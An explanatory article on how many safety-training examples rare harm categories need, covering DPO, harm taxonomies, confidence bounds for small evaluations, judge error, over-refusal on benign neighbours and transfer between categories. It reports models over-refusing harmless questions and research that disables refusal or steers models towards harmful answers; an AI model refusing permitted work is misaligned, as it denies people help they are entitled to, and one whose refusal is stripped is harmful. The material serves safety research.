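# How much safety training data rare harm categories need

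## What makes a harm category rare in safety training

Safety training teaches a language model how to respond to requests that could lead to harm. It comes after pretraining, when the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and it uses much smaller sets of examples that show good answers or compare better answers with worse ones. Developers sort these examples into harm categories, such as malware, self-harm or fraud. Some categories have thousands of examples, while others have a few dozen or none.

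A harm category is rare if the safety training data contains few examples of it, however often users raise it. Developers need to know how many examples it takes for a model to handle such a category properly, and what they can do when they cannot get that many.

### Demonstrations and preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the answers the model should learn to give. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make each answer more probable given its prompt. It does this by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, averaged over the dataset, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$. The answer need not be a refusal. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample that would serve as a demonstration, in which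 a user writes that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The answer responds warmly, explains that ChatGPT is there to add to what other people offer, not replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better, which in safety data means safer. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 166,800 such pairs, gives the example of a user who asks how to get the most effective poisons. One answer begins to comply and the other declines. Annotators mark the refusal as safer, but they judge helpfulness separately, so they can still mark the first answer as more helpful.

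Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on these pairs. In words, it raises the probability of the safer answer relative to the harmful one, measured against where both stood before training. In symbols:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

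Here $y^+$ is the safer answer, $y^-$ the harmful one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over all pairs. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model after SFT, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes drift from that copy.

Earlier methods fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to maximise its scores. Rafailov and colleagues removed the need for a separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the best model that stays close to the reference has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A comparison uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that term cancels and the model's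 own probabilities can replace the reward model.

At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero and the loss on each pair is 0.69. Suppose training makes the safer answer ten times as probable and the harmful answer a tenth as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression becomes 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.49. The pair's weight in the next update also falls, from 0.50 to 0.39, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. This helps a rare category a little, because pairs from the common categories have less influence on updates once the model has learned them. But a pair's weight can never exceed 1, so the weighting cannot make up for missing pairs.

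The answer marked "safer" in a pair can still be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that a language model judged 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe. A category can therefore have many pairs but few that teach an acceptable answer.

### How lists of harms differ

A harm taxonomy is a list of harm categories with their definitions, and there is no standard one. Ji and colleagues use 19 categories. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test set of 440 harmful prompts, uses 44 categories with ten prompts each. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) describes two other widely used datasets, HEx-PHI with 11 categories and BeaverTails with 14.

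The lists also divide harms differently. HEx-PHI has one category for illegal activity, which Xie and colleagues split into fraud, animal-related crimes and others. Legal advice and political campaigning appear on some lists but not others. BeaverTails and HEx-PHI each have a category for child abuse, whereas Ji and colleagues place the exploitation of children at the severe end of "sexual content". Their list has no self-harm category, so a count of self-harm examples by label would be zero, even if relevant prompts are filed under psychological or physical harm. Rarity therefore depends partly on the list, because broad categories hide topics with few examples, and splitting them creates small categories that nobody had noticed.

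To compare ten earlier test sets, Xie and colleagues merged their categories into one list. They had GPT-4 sort the prompts into it, read the prompts that didn't fit, and revised the list until all four reviewers agreed that it needed no more changes. Self-harm had less than a third as many prompts as fraud, and animal-related crimes and violations of personal privacy also had few. After quality filtering, many categories had too few prompts for a balanced set, so the team had to write new prompts. These gaps remained even with ten separately built test sets combined, which is a bad sign for training sets, although their gaps may be different.

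### Share, count and sample efficiency

A category can make up a small share of the data and still contain many examples. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) is a dataset of images and text for training guard models, which are separate classifiers that label content as safe or unsafe. Of its 528,916 labelled requests, 3,103 (0.59%) are about radicalization.

A category's share of the data starts to matter when developers train on a sample or mix safety data with other training data. A random sample of 1,000 examples from that dataset would contain about six on radicalization. Malware and cyberattacks make up 2.1% of the training prompts of Kumar and colleagues, and a category with that share would have 21 examples in a mix of 1,000. Models train on small batches, and with 32 examples per batch, about half the batches would contain nothing from that category. SFT and DPO both average their loss over all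 examples, so the other 979 largely determine how the model changes. Whether the model improves less on the rare category as a result depends on transfer, meaning improvement on one harm category caused by training on others.

The same arithmetic distorts test results. A model might answer harmfully on 60% of prompts in a category that makes up 2.1% of the test, and on 1% of all other prompts. Its overall harmful response rate, the share of harmful test prompts that it answers harmfully, would be 2.2%, which looks fine despite the high failure rate in that one category.

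A harm category can be rare in training data and still be severe. Ji and colleagues grade severity separately from category, and their top level covers harms to whole groups that call for a national or international response. Xie and colleagues argue that failures in neglected categories can be as severe as failures in the common ones. The guard model described in *DT-Guard* (2026) reflects the same view, since its training corpus deliberately keeps some "sparse but deployment-critical categories" while limiting the dominant ones.

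Sample efficiency, for a single harm category, is the number of examples needed to bring its harmful response rate below a target at a fixed level of over-refusal. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Write $H_c(n)$ for the harmful response rate in category $c$ after training with $n$ examples from it, and $R(n)$ for the over-refusal rate of the same model. With a target $\tau$ and a ceiling $\rho$, the number is

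$$n_c^* = \min\{\,n : H_c(n) < \tau \ \text{ and } \ R(n) \le \rho\,\}$$

A smaller $n_c^*$ means better sample efficiency. The ceiling on over-refusal is essential because a model that refuses everything has a harmful response rate of zero, and a few examples may be enough to produce one. Such a model would also refuse a question about which houseplants are poisonous to cats. This question is a benign neighbour of the poison request above, meaning a harmless prompt that shares words or a topic with a harm category. The value of $n_c^*$ is also specific to one starting model, one training method and one mix of other data. There is no reason to expect the same $n_c^*$ for fraud and for psychosis, or for two models of different sizes.

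### Why some categories stay small

Sometimes few people ask. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often signs of mental distress appear in ChatGPT conversations:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Messages per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 10 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 50 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 30 |

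The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that all these estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people and 0.07% is about 560,000.

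Messages with signs of psychosis or mania are hard to find, even for a company that has all of its users' messages. If a million messages included 100 with such signs, a detector that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would find 99 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A reviewer would read roughly a hundred flagged messages for each real one.

Training data for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can have a similar problem. *StepSafe* (2026) built its training data from recorded agent runs, which contained few examples of the violations that agents rarely commit. It added 512 unsafe runs by red-teaming, which means provoking failures on purpose. The share of faults in reporting grew 7.9-fold, but environmental harm remained essentially uncovered.

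Other material is illegal to hold. Knowingly possessing child sexual abuse material is a federal crime in the United States, and Orrick's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024) explains that the law treats AI-generated images the same way. Some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing, but Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that these exemptions don't protect testers from federal law. The news site DIGIT reported that criminal liability kept developers in Britain from testing their models for this harm. In response, the government proposed in November 2025 to let "authorised testers" do so, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

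How much this limits training depends on the kind of example. The laws Orrick describes concern images, and a developer can write a text demonstration of a refusal without putting abusive content in the answer. Preference pairs are harder to create because someone has to produce, store and read the harmful answer that is rejected. Even where the law permits this, reading such material all day can harm annotators. Synthetic examples, which a model writes, ease only part of the problem.

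A model can still behave well in a category where training material is scarce. In tests reported in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August 2025 version of GPT-5 avoided disallowed answers on 90.6% of deliberately difficult prompts about sexual content involving minors. The rate was only 65.3% for prompts about threatening harassment, a subject with no comparable legal barrier.

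Some categories may be rare because their examples are hard to label. Ji and colleagues employed 28 crowd workers at about $8 to $9 an hour, but acknowledge that legal, medical and financial uses need expert annotators. Biology does too, since few annotators can tell whether an answer would help someone grow a pathogen or only repeats a textbook. For its work on mental health, OpenAI had more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors write ideal answers and rate the model's. They agreed on 71 to 77% of ratings. Even expert labels are therefore noisy, and a category with 21 examples has few other labels to average out a doubtful one.

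Finally, a harm can be too new to have a category. People talked to chatbots about their delusions before anyone used the term "chatbot psychosis", which Raicu uses in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests only in October 2025. On the new tests, the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers to 50.7% of the prompts about emotional reliance and 27.3% of those about delusions, psychosis and mania. The updated October model reached 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores do not describe ordinary conversations, and it did not disclose how many training examples the improvement took. When the August model was released, the same set of tests had eleven other categories. The model averaged 81% on those, but that average did not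 measure how it responded to users experiencing psychosis.

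## Measuring how a model handles a rare category

To find out how a model handles a rare category, a developer has to score that category separately, before and after training. An overall average can hide a weak result in one category, even when every category has the same number of test prompts. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested how well 24 systems flag harmful prompts, using 100 prompts in each of 11 categories. GPT-5.2 flagged 89.5% of the harmful prompts overall, but only 64.4% of the hate speech prompts and 66.6% of the self-harm prompts.

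The developer also can't infer the missing score from the others. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that gives each model one safety score. They tried to predict which of 398 prompts from HarmBench, one of the leaderboard's test sets, each of 81 models would pass. Their predictions were better when they estimated a separate refusal ability for each of seven harm domains than when they estimated a single general one (a log-loss of 0.255 against 0.322, where lower is better). Grouping the prompts by the form of the request worked almost as well, so topic may not be the real cause. Either way, a model's general tendency to refuse is a poor guide to how it handles one kind of prompt.

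### How many test prompts a category needs

Suppose a model answers none of $n$ test prompts harmfully. If its true harmful response rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent draws from the category, this result has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is 26% for ten prompts and 3% for 100. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, so the bound is roughly $3/n$. This approximation, called the "rule of three", is slightly too high for small tests (it gives 30% for ten prompts).

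If $k$ of the answers are harmful, the exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

One harmful answer in ten raises the bound from 26% to 39%. For an interval with both a lower and an upper limit, the Wilson interval is a good approximation. The familiar "plus or minus" interval, which assumes a normal distribution, is a bad choice here because it has zero width when there are no failures, implying certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports a simulation in which, even with 100 data points, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

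| Test prompts | Upper bound if no answer is harmful | Wilson interval if 30% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 11–60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 17–48% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 22–40% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25–35% |

To show with 95% confidence that a model's rate of harmful answers in a category is below 5%, a developer needs at least 59 prompts with no harmful answers. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes at least 299. It is wise to plan for more prompts, because even a model with a true rate of 1% has a 45% chance of giving at least one harmful answer to 59 prompts and failing the 5% test.

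Finding out whether training helped takes more prompts still. To tell rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart with 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of that size four times in five, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

prompts, where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to the power. Telling 30% from 15% takes 118 prompts per model, and telling 10% from 5% takes about 430. Published comparisons can fall short of this. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) re-examined a claim that OpenAI's o1 improved on earlier models in both harmful answers and over-refusal. On XSTest, a public over-refusal test of 250 prompts, o1 got about 232 right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 222. A gap that size would arise by chance about one time in eight.

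The formula assumes that each model gets different prompts. If both get the same ones, the developer can use McNemar's test, which looks only at prompts where the two results differ. In *BELLS-O*, the guard model Qwen3Guard caught 34 harmful prompts that another guard model, PolyGuard, missed, and missed 12 that PolyGuard caught. McNemar's test gives $p = 0.002$ for this difference, whereas treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give about 0.05. Using the same prompts before and after training can also greatly reduce the number needed. If training fixes the model's responses to 17% of the prompts and breaks them on 2%, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 30% to 15% takes about 64 prompts instead of 118.

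### Ten prompts per category, and a hundred

SORRY-Bench has only ten prompts per category. Xie and colleagues took one answer per prompt from each of 56 models and presented the results as a grid, so each model's score in a category is based on ten answers. If a model's true failure rate were exactly 10% in all 44 categories, about 15 categories would show no failures by chance, and about three would show a rate of 30% or more. A developer who picks the worst-looking category from such a grid should test it again with new prompts before collecting any training data.

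Averaging over models only partly helps. Xie and colleagues found average rates of 9% to 11% across the 56 models for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes. Each average uses 560 answers, so it is precise for the category's ten prompts, but the category is much wider than that. Some prompts may also not count as harmful under a different list of harm categories. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) ran all 440 prompts through Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 14 categories, which labelled only 353 unsafe.

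One hundred prompts per category are enough to show that the gaps in BELLS-O are real. The interval for GPT-5.2 on self-harm runs from 57% to 75%, well below its overall score. But 100 prompts are hard to find for some categories. For most categories, Waibl and colleagues wrote 30 by hand, took 40 from existing datasets and had a model write 30. They refused on ethical grounds to hand-write prompts about harm to minors, and existing datasets had too few, so 70 of the 100 prompts in that category are synthetic.

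An uncensored model read example prompts from an existing dataset, sorted them into subtypes and wrote instructions for generating more. It then wrote prompts in batches of 15, each time with a list of all earlier prompts so that it wouldn't repeat them. Claude Haiku 4.5, which apparently would read such prompts but not write them, filtered a pool of about 100 for quality and variety, and the researchers checked the final 70.

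Synthetic prompts can distort the scores. In the first run, a small Mistral model scored highest, at 97%, but a Mistral model had also written the synthetic prompts. After a different model paraphrased them, the score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores did not change much. Synthetic prompts were still easier for 20 of the 24 systems, by a median of 2.8 points. The two Claude models had the largest gaps, 19.6 and 12.2 points, possibly because a Claude model had filtered the prompts. High scores on harm to minors are therefore less reliable than the same scores in other categories.

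Rewording prompts also enlarges a test, but the versions are not independent. One part of BELLS-O uses only ten harmful requests, disguised with hundreds of jailbreaks meant to get them past a model's safeguards. Waibl and colleagues estimate a "design effect" of about 53 for this part, so 1,000 of its prompts carry about as much information as 19 independent ones.

### Several answers to the same prompt

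A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority of 20 answers to the same prompt. A single answer matched that majority 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 95% of the time.

Extra answers are cheap, but they can't replace extra prompts. With $m$ prompts and $k$ answers to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

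$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variation between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ the variation between answers to one prompt. Only the second term shrinks as $k$ grows. Asking ten prompts 100 times each yields 1,000 answers about the same ten requests.

Repeated answers are essential for measuring how likely a model is to fail on a prompt that it nearly always refuses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 openly harmful prompts. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. The second figure is a share of prompts rather than a harmful response rate, so a prompt that produces harm once in 10,000 answers has a 63% chance of counting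 towards it. But even failures this rare will happen in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Sampling 10,000 answers per prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made a less safe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. They then sampled from this copy and corrected for the change:

$$\hat{Q}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

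Here $p$ is the probability of answer $y_i$ under the original model, $q$ is its probability under the unsafe copy, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the copy is 200 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/200. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

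The same work shows that rewording a prompt can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model rephrase each prompt 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For the model Phi-4, one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, while its worst rephrasing had a 19% chance.

They also forecast the worst case among future prompts. If a share $F$ of prompts has a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds it is $1 - F^n$. The forecasts were accurate, but the researchers had split the rephrasings at random, so versions of the same prompt probably fell on both sides of the split. New requests in a category with few test prompts would be harder to forecast.

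### Errors by the judge

Nobody reads thousands of answers by hand, so another model usually judges them. If the judge catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and correctly passes a share $c$ of safe ones, the measured rate $q$ and the true rate $p$ are related by

$$q = sp + (1-c)(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. If training cuts the true rate of harmful answers from 10% to 2%, the measured rate falls from 11.7% to 4.7%. The improvement looks smaller than it is, and most of the answers still flagged are false alarms. The problem is worse for tail risks. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms for every harmful answer.

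The correction needs values of $s$ and $c$ for the rare category. When GPT-5.2 judged answers in *BELLS-O*, it caught 99.8% of harmful answers about physical harm but 82.6% of those about cheating, plagiarism and spam. It flagged none of the 300 harmless exchanges, but these were ordinary requests with ordinary answers. Cautious or partial answers to harmful prompts are much harder to judge, so people should label a sample of them from the rare category. Agreement between several judges can't replace these labels. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) uses three judges and flags low agreement, but still checks correctness separately, since all three could make the same mistake.

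Some judge models fail to return a verdict on harmful content. Xie and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, when asked to reason step by step, often declined because the prompt it was shown was harmful. Google's filters blocked about a third of the exchanges about harm to minors that Waibl and colleagues sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dropping such cases biases the result, as *JudgeSense* (2026) argues, because they are not a random sample. A simple precaution is to report the harmful response rate twice, first counting every missing verdict as harmful and then as safe.

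### Over-refusal on benign neighbours

A developer can pair each harmful test prompt with a similar benign one to check that the model isn't giving fewer harmful answers just by refusing everything. For example, a request for an email that tricks people into giving up their card details could be paired with a question about how to recognise such an email.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used pairs like this in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* to compare ways of making models refuse. On crime, two methods made Gemma-3-4B refuse similar shares of the harmful prompts, 90.2% and 90.8%, but the first also refused 68.0% of the harmless prompts and the second only 2.8%. The comparison was fair because the researchers had first tuned the methods to refuse harmful prompts at similar rates.

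Youden's $J$ combines the two rates by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the refusal rate on harmful ones. It is 0.22 for the first method and 0.88 for the second. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses $J$ for prompts about biological research. Kimi K2.6 refused these prompts more often than any other model tested, but its $J$ was near zero. Developers should still report both rates, because a model that refuses half of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones has the same $J$ as one that refuses all of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones.

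The benign test prompts have to be close to the rare category itself. The 300 benign prompts in BELLS-O are deliberately clear-cut, so a low error rate on them is weak evidence about performance on benign questions close to self-harm or fraud. The number of prompts also matters, because a model that refuses none of ten could still have an over-refusal rate of up to 26%.

### Measuring a learning curve

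To find how many examples a category needs, a developer trains copies of the same starting model on different numbers of examples, such as 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, and tests each copy. Plotting the harmful response rate against the number of examples gives a learning curve, and researchers have published several for safety data. The run with zero examples should still include all the other safety data, because any improvement in that run comes from transfer or from the extra training.

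A developer needs to set aside test prompts before training on a rare category. With only 120 prompts, it may have to reserve 100 for testing, because it otherwise can't tell whether training on the other 20 helped. Test prompts take less work to produce than demonstrations, since nobody has to write ideal answers for them.

Near-duplicates of test prompts must stay out of the training data, or the curve will partly measure memorisation. Exact matching finds few of them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled 1,973 prompts from five test sets and removed only 27 as duplicates. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* removes prompts whose Jaccard similarity, the number of words two prompts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two, is above 0.8. "How do I pick a lock" and "How do I pick a padlock" score 0.71, so this filter would keep both. Grouping prompts by scenario or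 source and assigning each whole group to either training or test is safer.

The training sets should be nested, so that each larger set contains the smaller ones. The developer shuffles the examples once and takes the first 10, the first 30 and so on. With separate draws, 30 poor examples could do worse than 10 good ones, and more data would falsely appear to hurt performance. A single shuffle still depends on which examples come first, so the developer should repeat the procedure with several shuffles and random seeds. The smallest sets need the most repeats, and they also take the least compute to train on if the rest of the data is small. If results at ten examples vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of five runs has a standard error of 3.6 points.

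When comparing training set sizes, it is easy to overlook that a model trained on more data may also take more training steps. With 32 examples per step, one pass over 320 examples takes 10 steps and one pass over 3,200 takes 100. If the model trained on 3,200 examples scores better, either the extra data or the extra steps could be the reason. Holding the number of steps constant removes this difference, but the model then sees each example in a smaller set more often. If the category is the only training data, 100 steps show each of 3,200 examples once, but show each of 10 examples 320 times, making overfitting more likely.

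Mixing the category into a large, fixed set of other data eases the problem, because the total number of examples then barely changes. With 10,000 other examples and 1,000 steps, the model sees each example about three times whether the category contributes 10 examples or 1,000. If that isn't possible, the developer can run the experiment with equal steps and again with equal passes, and check whether the curves agree.

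The same judge should also score all the models in the same period. Waibl and colleagues found that the rate at which GPT-5.2 flagged harmful prompts had fallen by 4.3 points in about six months, although the model's version number was the same. They could not identify the cause. A developer who compares a new model with an old baseline score could mistake a shift like that for the effect of training.

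## What a rare category gains from training on other harms

Training a model to refuse requests for help with fraud can also make it give fewer harmful answers about weapons. A developer should measure this transfer before collecting any weapons examples, because it comes from data the developer already has.

A simplified model of refusal shows how this can happen. Suppose a language model represents each prompt internally as a vector $x$ and refuses with probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot x)$, where training changes the weights $w$. One SFT step on a fraud request $x_f$, with a refusal as the target answer, adds $\eta(1-p)\,x_f$ to the weights, where $\eta$ is the step size. The score $w \cdot x_w$ of a weapons request $x_w$ then changes by

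$$\eta(1-p)\; x_f \cdot x_w$$

If the two vectors were at right angles, this would be zero. But suppose each is the sum of a shared part $g$, which marks the request as harmful, and a part for its topic, $c_f$ or $c_w$, with all three parts at right angles to each other. The change for the weapons request is proportional to $|g|^2$, and the change for another fraud request is proportional to $|g|^2 + |c_f|^2$. If $|g|^2 = 0.6$ and $|c_f|^2 = 0.4$, the weapons request gets 60% of the benefit that the other fraud request gets.

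A harmless question about fraud contains $c_f$ but not $g$, so its score also rises, by 40% as much as that of another fraud request, which leads to over-refusal. Demonstrations that answer such questions helpfully move the weights back along $c_f$ without changing them along $g$. In this simple model, including these demonstrations in the training data therefore limits over-refusal without weakening transfer.

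Researchers have looked inside real models, which have many layers and billions of weights, for both a general harm signal that contributes to refusal and signals specific to each category.

### A general signal and category signals

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe separates one kind of harmful prompt, such as employment scams, from harmless ones. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variance across the 55 probes. But the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, so part of that shared direction could reflect topic or style instead of harm.

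Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, controlled for this with matched pairs. One pair asks for a plan to grow either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes in a hidden indoor operation. They built 100 pairs for each of 11 categories, plus 100 drawn from all the categories together, and used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The average difference in activations between the harmful and harmless prompts gave a vector $v_c$ for each category and a general vector $v_g$. Subtracting the general part leaves what they call the category residual:

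$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

where $\hat{v}_g$ is $v_g$ scaled to length 1. To find out whether a residual carries any harm signal of its own, they added it to the model's activations on a harmless instruction and asked the model if that instruction could cause harm.

The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made the models answer "yes" most often. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and the other five, including fraud and malware, had little or none. The ranking of categories was almost identical across the three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. The models therefore seem to represent fraud as harmful mainly through the general signal, while hate speech also has its own signal. If so, training on other harms should help more with a rare kind of fraud than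 with a rare kind of hate speech. Park and colleagues did not train any models, so this prediction is untested. Most residuals also strengthened the general signal in later layers, which could help transfer even for hate speech.

Recognising harm did not always lead to refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate residual raised the share of "yes" answers by 60.6 points but made the model refuse 1.0% of harmless instructions. The residual for illegal activity raised "yes" answers by 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless instructions.

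Models also hold enough information to tell most harms apart. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear readout on 10,583 harmful prompts to detect ten categories. Given one prompt from a category and one from outside it, the readout scored the first higher 88.9% to 97.2% of the time, with harassment lowest and hate highest. Suicide and self-harm reached 94.9%, based on 38 test prompts. The average was already 90.3% at the first layer, so much of this accuracy may come from recognising particular words.

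Refusal seems to depend on the general signal in some models but not in others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of a model's internal state between matched requests and measured how much its tendency to refuse changed. In OLMo-3-7B, swapping a single harm direction had about as much effect as swapping a wider set of directions for moral content, though this result rests on 42 pairs of requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal depended on the wider set, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear.

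Refusals may be largely interchangeable across categories. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes earlier work that extracted a refusal direction for each of eleven categories in two models. Steering along any of these directions produced similar amounts of refusal, and the directions differed mainly in how the model refused.

### Removing the weights behind one harm

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested whether different harms depend on the same weights. They disabled refusal in three models, collected their harmful answers, and gave each weight $W$ the score

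$$W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the harmful answer. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero would make that answer less likely. They zeroed the weights with the most negative scores, sparing any that mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

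For the transfer test, the researchers chose the weights using a single category, such as malware, after deleting every prompt that also belonged to the test category. Removing these weights substantially reduced harmful answers in the test category for almost all pairs of categories. Extra refusals cannot explain this, because they had disabled refusal and started each answer with a few compliant words. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

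This is good evidence that harms share weights in models that have already had safety training, but weaker evidence about a category that safety training left out. Orgad and colleagues also compared successive training stages of OLMo-3-7B, allowing pruning to lower accuracy on trivia questions by up to ten points. With refusal disabled, pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% in the SFT version and 94.1% in the version after DPO. Safety training may therefore make these weights separable, and a category it never covered might not depend on the same ones. The weights that produce harmful answers also overlap very little with those behind refusal, so training on refusals could transfer through a different mechanism.

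The shared weights also affect how models respond to harmless questions on related topics. After pruning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. Qwen2.5-14B refused only 1.4%, but apologised before answering in 73.0% of cases.

### Training on harassment, testing on chemical weapons

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured transfer by training models on one kind of harm and testing them on others. They call this transfer "emergent alignment", by analogy with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave much more widely.

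The researchers started from a version of Mistral 7B that they had trained only to be helpful. On 240 prompts from HarmBench, 92.1% of its answers were harmful. To make safety demonstrations, they had this model answer harmful prompts, then had a much larger model, Hermes 3 405B, criticise and rewrite the answers according to a written constitution. They used four constitutions, based on consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and the idea that an AI should be subordinate to humans.

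Each training set combined 500 demonstrations of ordinary helpful answers with 500 about safety. For each constitution, the safety demonstrations covered many categories for one "broad" model, only harassment for one "narrow" model, and only illegal acts for another. Every model trained on the same number of examples, so the comparison isolates the effect of their variety.

The researchers made sure that two test categories were absent from the corresponding narrow data. Claude and Gemini each checked 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and the researchers removed the two flagged prompts. They ran the same check for misinformation on 700 prompts about illegal acts and found none. The table shows harmful response rates in percent, averaged over the four constitutions, with these two categories in bold.

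| Test category (prompts) | Before safety training | Broad | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological (42) | 97.6 | 10.1 | **39.3** | 9.0 |
| Cybercrime (52) | 89.2 | 12.4 | 32.5 | 15.4 |
| Harassment (21) | 85.7 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| Other harmful content (18) | 95.6 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Illegal acts (53) | 93.2 | 6.7 | 16.4 | 9.7 |
| Misinformation (54) | 90.7 | 9.1 | 26.7 | **20.5** |
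| All (240) | 92.1 | 8.6 | 24.8 | 13.1 |

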